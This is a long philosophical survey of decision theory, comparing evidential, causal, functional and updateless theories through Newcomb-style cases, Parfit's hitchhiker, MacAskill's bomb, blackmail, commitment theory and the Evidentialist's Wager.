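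Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer have a case that goes the other way. A seller offers two closed boxes at $1 each, and the agent may buy one of them or neither. The seller, whose predictions of her choice are right 75% of the time, has put $3 in each box he predicted she would not buy. The box she buys contains $3 only if he was wrong, so on average she pays $1 for $0.75, and an evidentialist therefore refuses to buy.

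A causalist buys a box. She can't think both boxes are more than 50% likely to be the one the seller expected her to buy, so she must think at least one has a 50% or higher chance of containing $3. That box is worth at least $1.50 to her, and it costs $1. If she notices that she leans towards one box, she should become more confident that it is empty, but that makes the other box more attractive, so she still has no reason to keep her dollar.

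The causalist can't blame her circumstances as easily here as in Newcomb's problem. At least one box always contains $3, so every agent could have made a profit of $2, and she could have avoided any loss by refusing. But she can still say that her circumstances were unfavourable, because people who buy the left-hand box mostly meet sellers who left it empty, while people who refuse mostly meet sellers who filled both. By Wells's standard, a comparison of winnings is trustworthy only if it doesn't reflect systematic differences in the agents' circumstances, so this comparison fails. An evidentialist will disagree about what an equal opportunity is, and think it is enough that everyone could have made the same $2 profit. A causalist who insists on the stricter standard can keep her theory, but she has to accept that she will go on buying boxes that she knows lose money on average for their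 buyers.

### Tournaments

Any single case may be unrepresentative, so some people have suggested a tournament. In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod had computer programs with different strategies play the prisoner's dilemma against one another many times. We could similarly put programs that follow different decision theories in a simulated world with predictors, blackmailers and twins, and compare their total payoffs.

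The result would depend on how often each kind of problem came up. Followers of EDT get $979,000 more on average than followers of CDT in Newcomb's problem, but $2,000 less in Wells's problem with the light. If the tournament consisted of only these two problems, EDT would win unless there were at least 490 of Wells's for every one of Newcomb's. Adding enough counterfactual muggings would let an updateless theory overtake both, since its followers gain an average of $4,950 each time. There is no natural set of proportions, and only a theory that did at least as well as its rivals in every problem would win whatever the proportions were. The organisers would still have to decide which problems were fair enough to include.

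Nobody knows how often agents will really meet each of these problems, so two people with different expectations about the future could reasonably design different tournaments to reflect those frequencies. Even if we knew the frequencies, programs that could recognise each problem could do better by switching to whichever theory earned most in it, and the tournament would no longer compare EDT with CDT.

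Even with agreed proportions, a causalist would object to how a tournament scores the theories. The score is the total that each theory's followers receive, which in Newcomb's problem includes the million dollars the predictor gives to programs it expects to take one box. The causalist would say that EDT's total rises because its followers get better boxes.

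## Can the standard for a right choice be separated from the procedure for choosing?

A tournament scores programs, and a program is a procedure for choosing. A causalist can accept the tournament's ranking and still deny that the winning program chooses rationally. She can do this only if a criterion of rightness, which states what makes a choice rational, can differ from a good decision procedure. The idea that a decision theory states what to maximise depends on the same distinction, because without it EDT and CDT would have to be judged by what happens to people who use them.

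### Right acts and useful methods

According to act utilitarianism, an act is right if no alternative would produce more wellbeing. Critics objected that nobody could apply this standard to real decisions, and that trying to do so led to paradoxes. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that they had confused an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for deciding what to do. A theory can succeed as an account of rightness even if it is hopeless as a decision procedure. J. L. Mackie still wrote in 1977 that the impracticality of act utilitarianism was a fatal objection to it.

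Utilitarians can also judge things other than acts by their effects. Adams (1976), in *Motive Utilitarianism*, points out that Jeremy Bentham judged motives this way, considering them good or bad only because they tend to produce pleasure or pain. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, describes an "indirect" utilitarianism in the style of R. M. Hare and Peter Railton, which distinguishes the criterion of right action from the procedure people should use to choose.

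Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) argues that a theory can be true even if it is self-effacing, meaning that people who accept it ought, by its own standard, to make themselves believe something else. In one of Parfit's examples, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a while, so threats no longer influence him and the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. Taking the drug was rational, even though much of what the man does after taking it is irrational.

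In decision theory, too, the best procedure for choosing may not select the best act, whichever definition of expected utility, E, we use. Let a* be the act with the highest E in some situation, and let d* be the procedure that E ranks as best for the agent to adopt. The procedure d* would output a* if calculation took no time or effort and a procedure affected the agent's life only through the acts it produced. But calculation takes time, and other people may respond to her procedure before she uses it.

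### Parfit's hitchhiker

Another of Parfit's examples is now the standard illustration. An agent is dying in the desert with no money on her. A driver will take her to the city only if he predicts that she will withdraw $1,000 and pay him when they arrive. He has no way to make her pay. Suppose the rescue is worth $1,000,000 to her, and the driver predicts correctly for 99% of people who would pay and 99% of people who wouldn't.

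Suppose he has taken her to the city and she is standing at the cash machine:

pay: $1,000,000 − $1,000 = $999,000

refuse: $1,000,000

U and V both have these values. She already knows that she is safe, so paying can't cause the rescue and refusing isn't evidence that it didn't happen. Both criteria favour refusing.

Now suppose that the driver hasn't seen her yet and she can decide what kind of agent to be:

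an agent who pays: 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010

an agent who refuses: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

U and V agree here too, because the driver will respond to what she is like. With these payoffs, both are higher for becoming someone who pays whenever the driver is right more than about 50.03% of the time. When the time comes to pay, though, paying will be a mistake by both measures.

Someone who separates the criterion from the procedure can accept both that refusing to pay is the rational act and that it is rational to be disposed to pay. An updateless theorist thinks the rational act is to pay.

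### One test for acts and for agents

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, uses the distinction to question whether FDT is a rival to EDT and CDT. He thinks that when Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT gets more utility, they usually mean that an agent would get the most utility over her lifetime by using it. That is a claim about procedures, whereas he takes EDT and CDT to be criteria for judging acts.

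MacAskill doubts that functional decision theory (FDT) is even the best procedure for making choices. The best procedure depends on the world the agent lives in, and in some worlds people might burn followers of FDT at the stake. It also depends on the agent's abilities, and MacAskill is glad that he follows rough rules instead of attempting the impossible calculations that any of these theories would require.

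Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that everyone can agree it would be great news that a beloved daughter follows FDT, so it would be strange if the correct theory were one that parents had reason to hide from their children. But this argument appeals to news value, and a causalist can welcome the news that her daughter took one box while still thinking the daughter should have taken both.

MacAskill prefers what he calls global CDT, which evaluates everything, including acts, characters and rules, by its causal expected utility. He thinks that defecting is the right act in a prisoner's dilemma, but that it can be right to be a person who cooperates. It will be right if the person faces such dilemmas repeatedly, if her record affects who is willing to deal with her, or if other people can tell what she is like. He objects to calling this "rational irrationality", because no single thing is both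 rational and irrational. When the hitchhiker pays, her act is irrational but the disposition behind it is rational.

Global CDT recommends both a disposition to pay and the act of refusing, but hardly anyone can combine them, because the driver rarely rescues people who would refuse. The two recommendations don't contradict each other, in the same way that the best engine on sale may not fit the best car on sale. But they have the awkward consequence that an agent who asks for advice in the desert should become someone who will ignore the advice she would get in the city.

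### Two kinds of claim about the same theory

In a 2019 online exchange, a writer sympathetic to CDT distinguished a standard, R_CDT, from a procedure, P_CDT. R_CDT is the claim that an act is rational only if it can be expected to cause the largest increase in value. P_CDT is the procedure of always choosing as R_CDT requires. A person who accepts R_CDT need not follow P_CDT or build a machine that does. Building a machine is an act, so R_CDT evaluates it by its effects, and a machine that takes one box will often have better effects than one that takes two. The writer thought that philosophers usually mean R_CDT by "CDT", while AI safety researchers usually mean something closer to P_CDT.

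The same writer defined R_UDT, on which an act is rational only if the best procedure would have selected it. The best procedure is the one that would have produced the most expected value if the agent had followed it throughout her life. R_UDT judges acts indirectly, much as rule utilitarianism judges them by whether they conform to the best rules. But it is still a criterion for acts, and it conflicts with R_CDT. R_UDT requires the hitchhiker to pay at the cash machine, while R_CDT requires her to refuse.

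We can accept the distinction between criteria and procedures without accepting MacAskill's view that FDT isn't a rival to CDT. A defender of FDT in the same exchange insists that its developers are proposing a criterion. They chose the word "functional" because they care which act an agent produces in response to what it observes, however it arrives at it. Demski, in comments on MacAskill's critique, similarly suggests that FDT evaluates an algorithm's output for a given input. This largely answers the complaint about impossible calculations, since an output can be the best one even if the agent found it by a rule of thumb.

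### Theories that recommend their own replacement

Demski argues that distinguishing these levels clarifies the main argument for FDT but doesn't answer it. He says that if agents could choose a procedure for their future problems, CDT and EDT would often recommend FDT, while FDT would recommend itself. He thinks the best procedures should follow the best policies, and the best policies should consist of the best acts.

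The defender of R_CDT agreed that it counts against a criterion if people who accept it should stop following it. But he thought R_UDT had a worse fault, because it sometimes requires an act that will definitely make things worse. The hitchhiker's case shows why no criterion can avoid both faults. Once she is in the city, paying will certainly leave her $1,000 poorer, so a criterion that never requires such acts must let her refuse. But by that same criterion, it will be better for her to have become someone who pays. The defender said he could do little more than report which fault seemed worse to him.

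Self-endorsement is also too easy to achieve to be much of a recommendation. The rule "Always keep the rule you have now" endorses itself, however bad it is otherwise. And FDT doesn't always endorse itself. If people burn FDT's followers at the stake, an agent who can choose her procedure should choose a different one. Demski's claim was about many of the problems that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, none of which is of this kind.

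A deeper worry is that an agent's acts are the outputs of its procedure. A program that runs a procedure for paying can't then refuse to pay. If we say that it had the right procedure but did the wrong thing, we are criticising it for something it could have avoided only by being a worse program. The same seems true of people if the driver can predict them, since what the hitchhiker does at the cash machine follows from what she is like.

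A causalist can reply that whether paying is irrational depends on the hitchhiker's options. If her disposition makes refusing impossible, refusing isn't one of her options and she isn't irrational to pay. If she can refuse but won't, we can still compare the two acts, and paying is worse. The driver's prediction that she will pay doesn't show that she is unable to refuse, any more than a friend's confident guess about her dinner order shows that she can't order something else. So it makes sense to separate the act from the procedure. But the causalist then has to say both that paying is a mistake and that the hitchhiker would have been foolish to prevent herself from making it.

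### What a commitment cannot reach

Demski's claim that CDT would often choose FDT needs a qualification about timing. Suppose the driver has watched the hitchhiker through binoculars and made up his mind, but hasn't yet told her. She has a pill that will make her pay if she reaches the city. The driver allowed for such pills and is still 99% accurate. Let p be her credence that he has decided to rescue her. Then

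U(take the pill) = p × $999,000

U(leave it) = p × $1,000,000

The pill can't change a decision the driver has already made, so a causalist leaves it. For an evidentialist, taking it is good evidence about what he decided:

V(take the pill) = 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010

V(leave it) = 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

What each theory favours therefore depends on when she chooses:

| When she chooses | Causal | Evidential | Updateless |
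|---|---|---|---|
| Before the driver has seen her | Being someone who pays | Being someone who pays | Being someone who pays |
| After he has decided, before she knows | Being someone who refuses | Being someone who pays | Being someone who pays |
| In the city | Refusing | Refusing | Paying |

A causal decision theorist who chooses a procedure today has reason to take account of predictions people will make later, because her choice can influence them, but not of predictions they have already made. Critics call the resulting procedure "son-of-CDT". It treats copies of the agent the same way. If somebody is going to copy her tomorrow, she can make the copy cooperative by making herself cooperative today. If somebody copied her yesterday, changing herself won't change the copy, and she will cooperate with a twin who may not.

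The defender of FDT in the 2019 exchange considered this arbitrary. Suppose an agent adopts son-of-CDT on her twentieth birthday, and later she and some friends who think as she does are deciding whether to vote. He argued that she would take account of similarities that developed during the following summer but ignore those from their shared childhood. The defender of CDT doubted that she would take account of either, since changing herself doesn't change her friends. In any case, a causalist can justify the date on principle, because nothing the agent does on her birthday can affect what happened before it.

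### A bomb at the end of the universe

MacAskill devised a harder case for FDT than the hitchhiker's, since the hitchhiker who pays at least gets home. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it, and the right box is empty but she must pay $100 to take it. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her to predict her choice, and put a bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one. The predictor left a note explaining that the simulation took the right box, so the bomb is in the left. The predictor makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. The agent is happy, is the last person in the universe, and will never face another prediction.

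CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends the left box, because if the agent's algorithm had output "left", the simulation would almost certainly have done the same, and there would have been no bomb. MacAskill thinks FDT's recommendation violates a basic constraint on any decision theory, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this constraint, an agent who is certain about the state of the world and about what each act will bring her should choose the act that brings the most.

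Demski answers that FDT does best by the probabilities that define the problem. Let B be the cost of burning to death, in dollars. Before the prediction, the average costs are

taking the left box: B ÷ 10²⁴

taking the right box: $100

Taking the left box is the better policy unless B is more than $10²⁶. Demski compares the agent who finds the bomb to a gambler who made a bet at excellent odds, lost, and complains that the bet was irrational.

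The comparison overlooks that the gambler has already lost her money, whereas the agent facing the bomb can still save her life for $100. Demski would reply that a decision problem should include a way for agents to get into it, and that an agent who takes the left box has almost no chance of getting into this one. That explains why it would have been wise for her to have a policy of taking the left box, but not why she should follow it on the one occasion when she knows it will kill her, unless we already accept that earlier probabilities determine which acts are right.

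Another commenter noticed that the case doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty left box, it would have taken that box, so the predictor must have put the bomb there by mistake. An updateless agent can then take the right box without giving up the benefits of taking an empty left one. If the simulation saw a bomb, the agent can't be sure that she isn't the simulation. Someone who cares only about herself might reason that her choice doesn't matter if she is a simulation, but that taking the left box will kill her if she is real, so she should take the right one. The commenter argued that updateless decision theory can't represent this selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me".

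According to Global CDT, taking the right-hand box is the correct act. A disposition to take the left-hand box might have been worth having before the prediction, but the predictor is dead, so acquiring it now would only get the agent killed.

### Blackmail and parenthood

Schwarz offers a less exotic case, in which someone has a secret that would ruin her and a blackmailer will keep it for a single payment of $1. He is extremely good, though not perfect, at predicting who will pay, and she will never be in a similar position again. Schwarz thinks that of course she should pay. According to him, FDT recommends refusing, because blackmailers are unlikely to approach people who refuse. He can't see how that is relevant, since he is asking what she should do now that somebody is blackmailing her.

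How good the blackmailer has to be depends on the stakes. Let ruin cost her $1,000,000, and suppose he approaches only people he expects to pay. If he misjudges people with probability e, the average costs are

paying policy: (1 − e) × $1

refusing policy: e × $1,000,000

Refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer makes fewer than about one mistake in a million. If he were 99% accurate, refusing would cost $10,000 on average and paying would cost 99 cents, so an updateless agent would pay, as Schwarz recommends. They disagree when the blackmailer almost never errs, and Schwarz grants that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. One defender of FDT replies that the person facing the blackmailer might be only a hypothetical version of herself in somebody's prediction. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is the real version, and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical.

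His second case is about whether to have children. A man is certain that having them would make him miserable, though he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably never have been born. Let life without children be worth 10 to him, life with children 2 and never existing 0, and suppose that his father did whatever FDT recommends with 90% probability. From the standpoint of somebody who doesn't yet know whether he will exist,

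FDT recommends children: 0.9 × 2 = 1.8

FDT recommends no children: 0.1 × 10 = 1

So according to FDT, he should have children. By U and V he shouldn't, since he already exists and the comparison is between 2 and 10. One commenter objected that the father would have had the same reason to have children, and so would the grandfather, so the story needs an endless line of ancestors. Schwarz replied that he didn't mean the match between generations to be perfect.

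This case is a problem for MacAskill's reading of FDT as well as for FDT itself. Schwarz imagines an engineer who wants to build an agent that gets as much utility as possible over its lifetime. The engineer would often prefer an agent who refuses blackmail, but wouldn't design the man in this case to have children, because his design couldn't affect what his father did. FDT therefore differs from a theory of the best procedure, at least if we judge procedures by what adopting them would cause.

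Schwarz thinks the engineer would do better to change what the agent wants. In his version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, each twin gets one year in prison if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. Suppose a twin cares as much about the other's sentence as about her own. If the other stays silent, their sentences total two years if she stays silent too and ten if she confesses. If the other confesses, the total is ten either way. Silence is never worse and sometimes better, so CDT allows her to choose it whatever she believes about her twin, and recommends it if there is any chance that the twin will stay silent. Similarly, a proud victim might prefer ruin to giving in, and a hitchhiker who would rather lose $1,000 than break her word would pay the driver.

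With the right utilities, the best act can be the one that the best procedure selects, without changing E or the set of options. Schwarz admits that his considerate causalist would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such problems practically never arise. His solution also doesn't help an agent who has reached the city with her selfish desires unchanged, because by those desires she should keep the money.

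### Different questions or different answers

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (Schmied, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a machine learning researcher, on why academic philosophers and supporters of updateless theories disagree. Christiano attributes much of the disagreement to different ideas about what decision theory is for and what words like "right" mean. He expects most causalists to agree that they should stop doing what is right if they could, and become the kind of person who ends up better off.

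The diagnosis fits the hitchhiker case well. Everyone agrees about what kind of person she should be before the driver sees her, and we could treat the remaining dispute as one about whether to call the payment "rational". The diagnosis fits the bomb case less well, because one side thinks the agent should spend $100 to stay alive, the other thinks she should burn to death, and they would still disagree about which box to take if nobody used the word "rational". The 2019 exchange also shows that some defenders of FDT are trying to answer the philosophers' question and think the philosophers have answered it wrongly.

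### A theory of commitment

Schmied proposes letting causalists and evidentialists keep the word "rational" and treating updateless advice as a separate subject, called commitment theory. Everybody agrees that it is often worth binding oneself in advance, for example to refuse blackmail. An agent could therefore make what Schmied calls the "great commitment", which is to do from now on whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. Commitment theory would study how we should bind our future selves to be irrational, leaving decision theory to study which choices are rational.

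A commitment theorist at the cash machine agrees that paying is irrational but pays anyway, out of something like loyalty to her past self. Schmied thinks this is psychologically possible, since people do something similar when they resolve to get up early and then get up without wanting to. The theory is meant to give the same practical advice as FDT without claiming that the agent controls the past. This includes the bomb case, where Schmied's version has a safe box containing a glitter bomb that will take hours to clean up. The committed agent is distraught and angry at the dead predictor, but she still takes the other box, which kills her.

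Schmied considers the great commitment better than global CDT, partly because global CDT assesses many separate dispositions and loses the single idea behind them. Global CDT also has trouble with problems that nobody anticipated. Suppose a predictor proposes a counterfactual mugging to an agent who has never thought about such cases, using a coin that was always bound to land tails. Once she knows how it landed, a disposition to pay is worth −$100 to her, and she has no earlier disposition to fall back on. The great commitment is supposed to handle this case, because under it she asks what she would have committed to before she knew the result.

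Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, objects in the comments that Schmied concedes too much. Dai doesn't want to accept that we should force our future selves to be irrational when there may still be a more elegant account of rationality, on which we should simply do what is rational. Schmied replies that the proposal is mainly a way to start a conversation, and suggests that rationality might have two parts, one for decisions and one for commitments. Dai worries that this would win converts in the short run but confuse the concept of rationality in the long run. Schmied doesn't regard the proposal as the final truth, and thinks that any real justification for taking the fatal box will involve metaphysics.

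Another commenter thinks that someone actually facing the bomb obviously shouldn't do what FDT recommends. Commitment theory can explain why the agent will take the box if her commitment is strong enough, and why it was once a good idea to have that commitment, but it doesn't give her a reason to be glad that the commitment held.

The great commitment is not tautologically good, though Schmied says it is, because it may have been good to commit to something last year without being good to commit to it now. Yudkowsky objects that a causalist who makes the great commitment ends up with son-of-CDT, which takes account only of predictions made after the commitment. Schmied answers that this hardly matters for human beings, because nobody has been predicting us accurately enough to distinguish people who will make the commitment from people who already follow FDT. That is probably true, so a causalist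 who expects to meet good predictors only in the future loses little by making the commitment. But if a predictor died before she was born, she never could have influenced the prediction, so she sees no benefit in committing. An evidentialist can still regard a commitment as good news while she doesn't know what the predictor did, but not once she has seen the bomb.

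## If payoffs cannot decide, what can?

Two people can calculate correctly and still give opposite advice to someone who finds the bomb in the left-hand box and must choose between paying $100 and burning to death. If one of them has the better definition of expected utility, it must be better by some standard. We can't use payoffs as that standard, because choosing how to count them is about as hard as choosing a theory, as Oesterheld suspected.

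### Reasons before verdicts

DiGiovanni (2026), in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, thinks most arguments in decision theory run in the wrong direction. They start from a case where it seems obvious what the agent should do, such as smoke or refuse to pay a blackmailer, and conclude that any theory that disagrees must be wrong. He imagines a clever friend who went to a casino and couldn't work out the odds of a new dice game, but found it obvious that he should play. The friend concluded that the winning outcomes must be the more likely ones, and that playing therefore maximised expected utility.

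DiGiovanni thinks that decision theorists risk making the same mistake:

1. To say that an agent should do A is to say that she has decisive reasons to do A.
2. If a feeling that she should do A justifies anything, the justification therefore comes from those reasons.
3. The feeling adds no support of its own.
4. So we shouldn't choose a decision theory because it agrees with such feelings, however strong they are.

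He thinks intuitions about reasons are different. "If A would certainly cause better consequences than B, prefer A" can be compelling in itself, and it doesn't imply a deeper reason behind it. Judgements about cases are still useful for finding reasons we might have missed, but we should then assess those reasons on their own merits.

He tries this on two of his own strong intuitions. The first is that the agent in the smoking lesion case should smoke, apparently because choosing isn't a matter of getting good news. The second is that an agent should cooperate with her exact twin, apparently because the twin is guaranteed to do whatever she does. But if she acts on a guarantee of something she doesn't cause, that looks a lot like choosing for the sake of good news. He must either explain why the guarantee matters without appealing to news, or reconsider his objection to choosing by news.

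FDT's explanation is that the agent is her algorithm, so she settles both choices. DiGiovanni doesn't object to believing this on independent grounds. He objects to treating the fact that it permits cooperation as a reason to believe it, since our view of what a decision-maker is should inform our view of what she ought to choose. He gives the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's argument as an example of the right kind. Spohn holds that an agent deliberating in front of Newcomb's boxes is learning what she had already decided. If that is right, even CDT recommends taking one box. DiGiovanni doesn't necessarily accept the argument, but it gives us something to assess besides the appeal of one-boxing.

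His target includes reflective equilibrium, the widely accepted method of adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit and support each other. He grants that a strong verdict might predict reasons that nobody has yet put into words. But we usually trust such predictions when people have had plenty of feedback or have a good record, and he has seen no such record for verdicts in decision theory. The verdicts can also be unstable. Yablo (2021) introduces a game in *World Domination in Decision Theory and Formal Epistemology* by warning that our intuitions shift when the "same" game is described differently.

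A spoof forum post, *VDT*, takes the opposite method, testing theories against our intuitions, to its limit with a theory that tells people to ask a chatbot. One commenter wonders what good the fancy theories are if the chatbot fits our intuitions better. If that were the only test, we would have no complaint against a chatbot that passed it. The natural complaint is that we could agree with all its answers and still not know what makes any of them right.

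### Testing principles on cases

The obvious reply to DiGiovanni is that we test principles on cases too. Dominance sounds compelling, but without restriction it implies that the student should not study. We judge that conclusion wrong, so we restrict the principle to states that are independent of the options.

DiGiovanni can answer that the case only drew attention to a reason, namely that studying makes passing more likely. That seems right about the student. It is less helpful in Newcomb's problem, where we have to decide whether the states must be causally or probabilistically independent. "Do what would bring you more money" and "do what you would expect to leave you with more money" both sound compelling until a predictor is involved. Then they conflict, and deciding which to give up means making a judgement about such cases. DiGiovanni's method stops either side from counting the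 obviousness of its answer as an extra reason, but it provides no way to weigh the reasons that remain.

He also says it is a category error to ask whether intuitions about reasons are reliable, because they don't predict anything. But evidentialists and causalists have conflicting intuitions about reasons. If one side is right, the other side's intuitions have misled many thoughtful people, so it is fair to ask whether such intuitions are reliable. If neither side is right, a reason may be compelling in itself only to some people.

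### What the world would have to be like

Schmied argues in *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* (2026) that the real disagreement about FDT and the updateless theories is about metaphysics. Suppose a nearly perfect predictor threatens to publish an embarrassing secret unless the victim pays $100. He loses a little by making the threat, so he threatens only people he expects to pay. Being someone who refuses is clearly an advantage, but why should an AI refuse if it has just been created and the threat arrives before it can commit itself to anything?

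Schmied sees three ways to make sense of refusing. There may be other branches of reality, and by refusing here the agent ensures that nobody blackmails it there. Refusing may change the past, or make the agent's present situation impossible, so that something else happened instead. Or the agent may be inside the abstract computation that is its own decision process, and the result determines whether the blackmail happens in the physical world. Schmied is sympathetic to these ideas and thinks people who accepted one of them would agree that refusing makes sense. But these ideas are claims about what exists and what an agent is, and most people wouldn't accept them without argument.

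The agent might also refuse because it could be a simulation that the predictor is running. Schmied sets this aside because updateless theories can recommend refusing even when the prediction is too crude to involve a detailed simulation. Suppose the predictor is right 60% of the time about both kinds of agent, and publication would cost the agent $120. The average costs are

paying policy: 0.6 × $100 = $60

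refusing policy: 0.4 × $120 = $48

Refusing is the better policy, though an agent that has already received the threat would save $20 by paying.

Several commenters on the post deny that refusing needs any unusual metaphysics. One compares it to probability theory, in which we calculate with possible worlds without believing they exist. Even a causalist in a deterministic world considers acts that she won't perform. Schmied replies that a causalist imagines only possibilities that she could make actual by choosing them, whereas the updateless agent reasons as though it could make its own present situation impossible. Another commenter thinks that someone with ordinary beliefs could count an act as good if it belongs to the most successful strategy. Schmied asks in what sense the strategy is successful for the newly created AI, which will be worse off if it refuses.

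A third commenter compares the AI's refusal to a player folding in a single game of poker because her equilibrium strategy was to roll dice and the roll meant "fold". Nobody thinks she needs strange metaphysics to do that. But in equilibrium a player randomises only between moves with the same expected payoff, so she loses nothing on average by folding, while the AI does lose something by refusing.

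Wei Dai points out that he was open about his assumptions in the post introducing updateless decision theory, where he described the decision-maker as a program that cares about what happens in other programs or mathematical structures. He allowed either that all these structures exist physically or that we have preferences about them directly. If we have such preferences, the theory doesn't need to assume that the structures exist physically. Schmied calls this second option a formal trick, on the grounds that people don't care about things they don't in some way feel to be real. That may be true of most people, but it is a claim about their psychology, and an agent who did care about such things wouldn't be contradicting herself.

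Dai also thinks the appeal to other worlds works for coins but not for arithmetic. There may be a world where the coin landed the other way, but if the predictor uses a distant digit of π instead, and the digit is even, it is even in every possible world. Schmied suggests that the agent could suppose it has miscalculated. Another commenter objects that this requires the agent to imagine itself malfunctioning, which is a poor substitute for considering what would follow if the digit were odd.

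Even if we grant that other branches exist, we still need a definition of expected utility. Suppose the coin in counterfactual mugging has landed tails here and heads in a branch that is just as real, and the agent cares about the total in both. If she pays, she can be sure that the predictor is giving her counterpart $10,000, so

V(pay) = $10,000 − $100 = $9,900

V(refuse) = $0

An evidentialist pays, without having to go back to her earlier probabilities. A causalist says that nothing she does here affects the other branch, so paying still costs her $100 and achieves nothing. If the agent is instead the computation that the predictor consults, a causalist can pay too, because the prediction then depends on what she does. An agent's options and utilities can therefore depend on metaphysical facts about what she is and what there is for her to care about. Those facts don't determine which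 probabilities to use. In the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, an evidentialist and a causalist can agree about everything that exists and still choose differently.

### Choosing while unsure

An agent who can't tell which theory is correct still has to act. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) argue that an altruistic agent in this position should generally follow EDT, even if she thinks CDT is considerably more likely to be correct.

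They use a version of Newcomb's problem in which the boxes contain doses of a cure for a fatal disease:

| | Ten doses in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 10 lives saved | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 11 lives saved | 1 |

If the predictor is 99% accurate, V is 9.9 for taking one box and 0.01 × 11 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.1 for taking both. The evidential stakes are 8.8 lives, the difference in V. The causal stakes are one life, because U is higher by 1 for taking both.

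Suppose the agent is 99% confident in CDT and 1% confident in EDT, and she multiplies each theory's stakes by her credence in it. Taking one box gets 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088, and taking both gets 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, so she takes both.

Suppose that eleven exact duplicates of her, too far away for her to influence, face the same choice with their own predictors and boxes. As an altruist, she cares about the people they could save. If she takes one box, she can be confident that they all do, so the evidential stakes rise to 12 × 8.8 = 105.6 lives, while the causal stakes are still one life. Weighted by her confidence in each theory, the case for taking one box is 0.01 × 105.6 = 1.056, and the case for taking both is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. She should therefore take one box, although she is 99% sure that CDT is right and that taking one box is a mistake.

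The other agents needn't be duplicates. If her taking one box made each of them only one percentage point more likely to do so, about 1,025 of them would be enough. MacAskill and colleagues consider this a modest number, because on one estimate the Earth alone could support 10¹⁶ future lives.

One defence of hedging compares two cases. In the first, the transparent box contains a stick of gum and the opaque box contains either a million doses or nothing. A causalist who takes only the opaque box has just the gum to lose, and most people will feel that she should take only that box. In the second, the transparent box contains a million doses and the opaque box contains either nothing or a million doses and some gum. Here taking both boxes seems right. In both cases V is higher for taking only the opaque box and U is higher for taking both, so anyone who shares these two reactions seems to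 be responding to how much is at stake according to each theory.

Hedging doesn't automatically favour EDT. MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, claimed that taking such uncertainty into account produces strong new arguments for the causal approach. In the later paper, the conclusion depends on whether more of the correlated agents tend to do what she does or the opposite. If more tend to do the opposite, V itself favours taking both boxes. If the two groups balance exactly, EDT is indifferent and CDT settles the matter, though MacAskill and colleagues think that would be a striking coincidence.

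An infinite universe creates a different problem because it might contain infinitely many duplicates, who would save infinitely many lives whichever choice they all made. We can't use V to rank the options until we add a rule for comparing infinite totals. MacAskill and colleagues try a rule that compares larger and larger regions around the agent, but it conflicts with the plausible principle that one world is better than another with the same people if somebody is better off in it and nobody is worse off.

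### Are the stakes comparable?

The wager counts a life in V as equal to a life in U. Comparisons like this are notoriously difficult between ethical theories, because a theory about maximising welfare and a theory about respecting rights have no obvious common unit. MacAskill and colleagues think the comparison is much easier here, because EDT and CDT are both theories of how an agent should pursue whatever she values. Both should therefore use her own utility function and differ only in their probabilities.

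Someone might object that this unfairly favours EDT. Suppose we put total and average utilitarianism on one scale by making them agree about a world with a single inhabitant. In a world of a million people, giving everyone one more unit of welfare would then count a million times as much on the total theory as on the average theory, so the total theory would nearly always prevail.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that their scale sometimes makes the stakes higher for CDT. In one case, an agent can take $10,000 for charity from one box, and another box may contain $20,000. Her evil twin faces the same choice with half the money, and will give whatever he gets to an organisation that undoes the charity's work. The causal stakes are $10,000. The evidential stakes would be $9,600 without the twin, but they fall to $4,800 because he will choose as she does.

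The example shows that a shared utility function doesn't always favour EDT, but not that the two kinds of stakes are comparable in the way the wager requires. A causalist can agree that the difference in V is 105.6 lives and still hold that her choice affects none of them. The wager assumes that, before any adjustment for credence, good news about 105.6 lives should weigh 105.6 times as much as one life she can save. That assumption isn't part of either theory, and it doesn't follow from their sharing a utility function.

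Robert Nozick proposed something similar in 1993. He held that both theories have real authority, and that the weights should measure how much authority each has, not our uncertainty about which is correct. The agent then maximises a weighted mixture of V and U, which is another definition of expected utility.

### A hedge that needs its own definition

Let c be the agent's credence in EDT, and suppose that she divides the rest of her credence among no theories except CDT. One way to hedge is to maximise

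M(A) = c × V(A) + (1 − c) × U(A)

M is also an expected utility, averaged over theories as well as states. Someone unsure whether to maximise V or U can also be unsure whether to maximise M. She might prefer the rule My Favourite Theory, under which she follows whichever theory she thinks most likely to be correct. With 99% credence in CDT, she would then take both boxes however many duplicates she has.

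An agent who is unsure whether to use M or My Favourite Theory needs a further rule for combining them, and she can be unsure about that rule too. MacAskill and colleagues call this regress a major challenge and assume that it has a solution. M also doesn't specify which value of c to use. The agent could use her present credence in EDT, or her credence in EDT supposing she takes one box. These differ if she thinks her choice is evidence about which theory is true, so the dispute between causal and evidential probabilities can arise again over the value of c.

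The wager is therefore advice for people who already accept a certain kind of hedging. It isn't evidence that V is the correct definition, and it has no effect on someone who gives EDT no credence.

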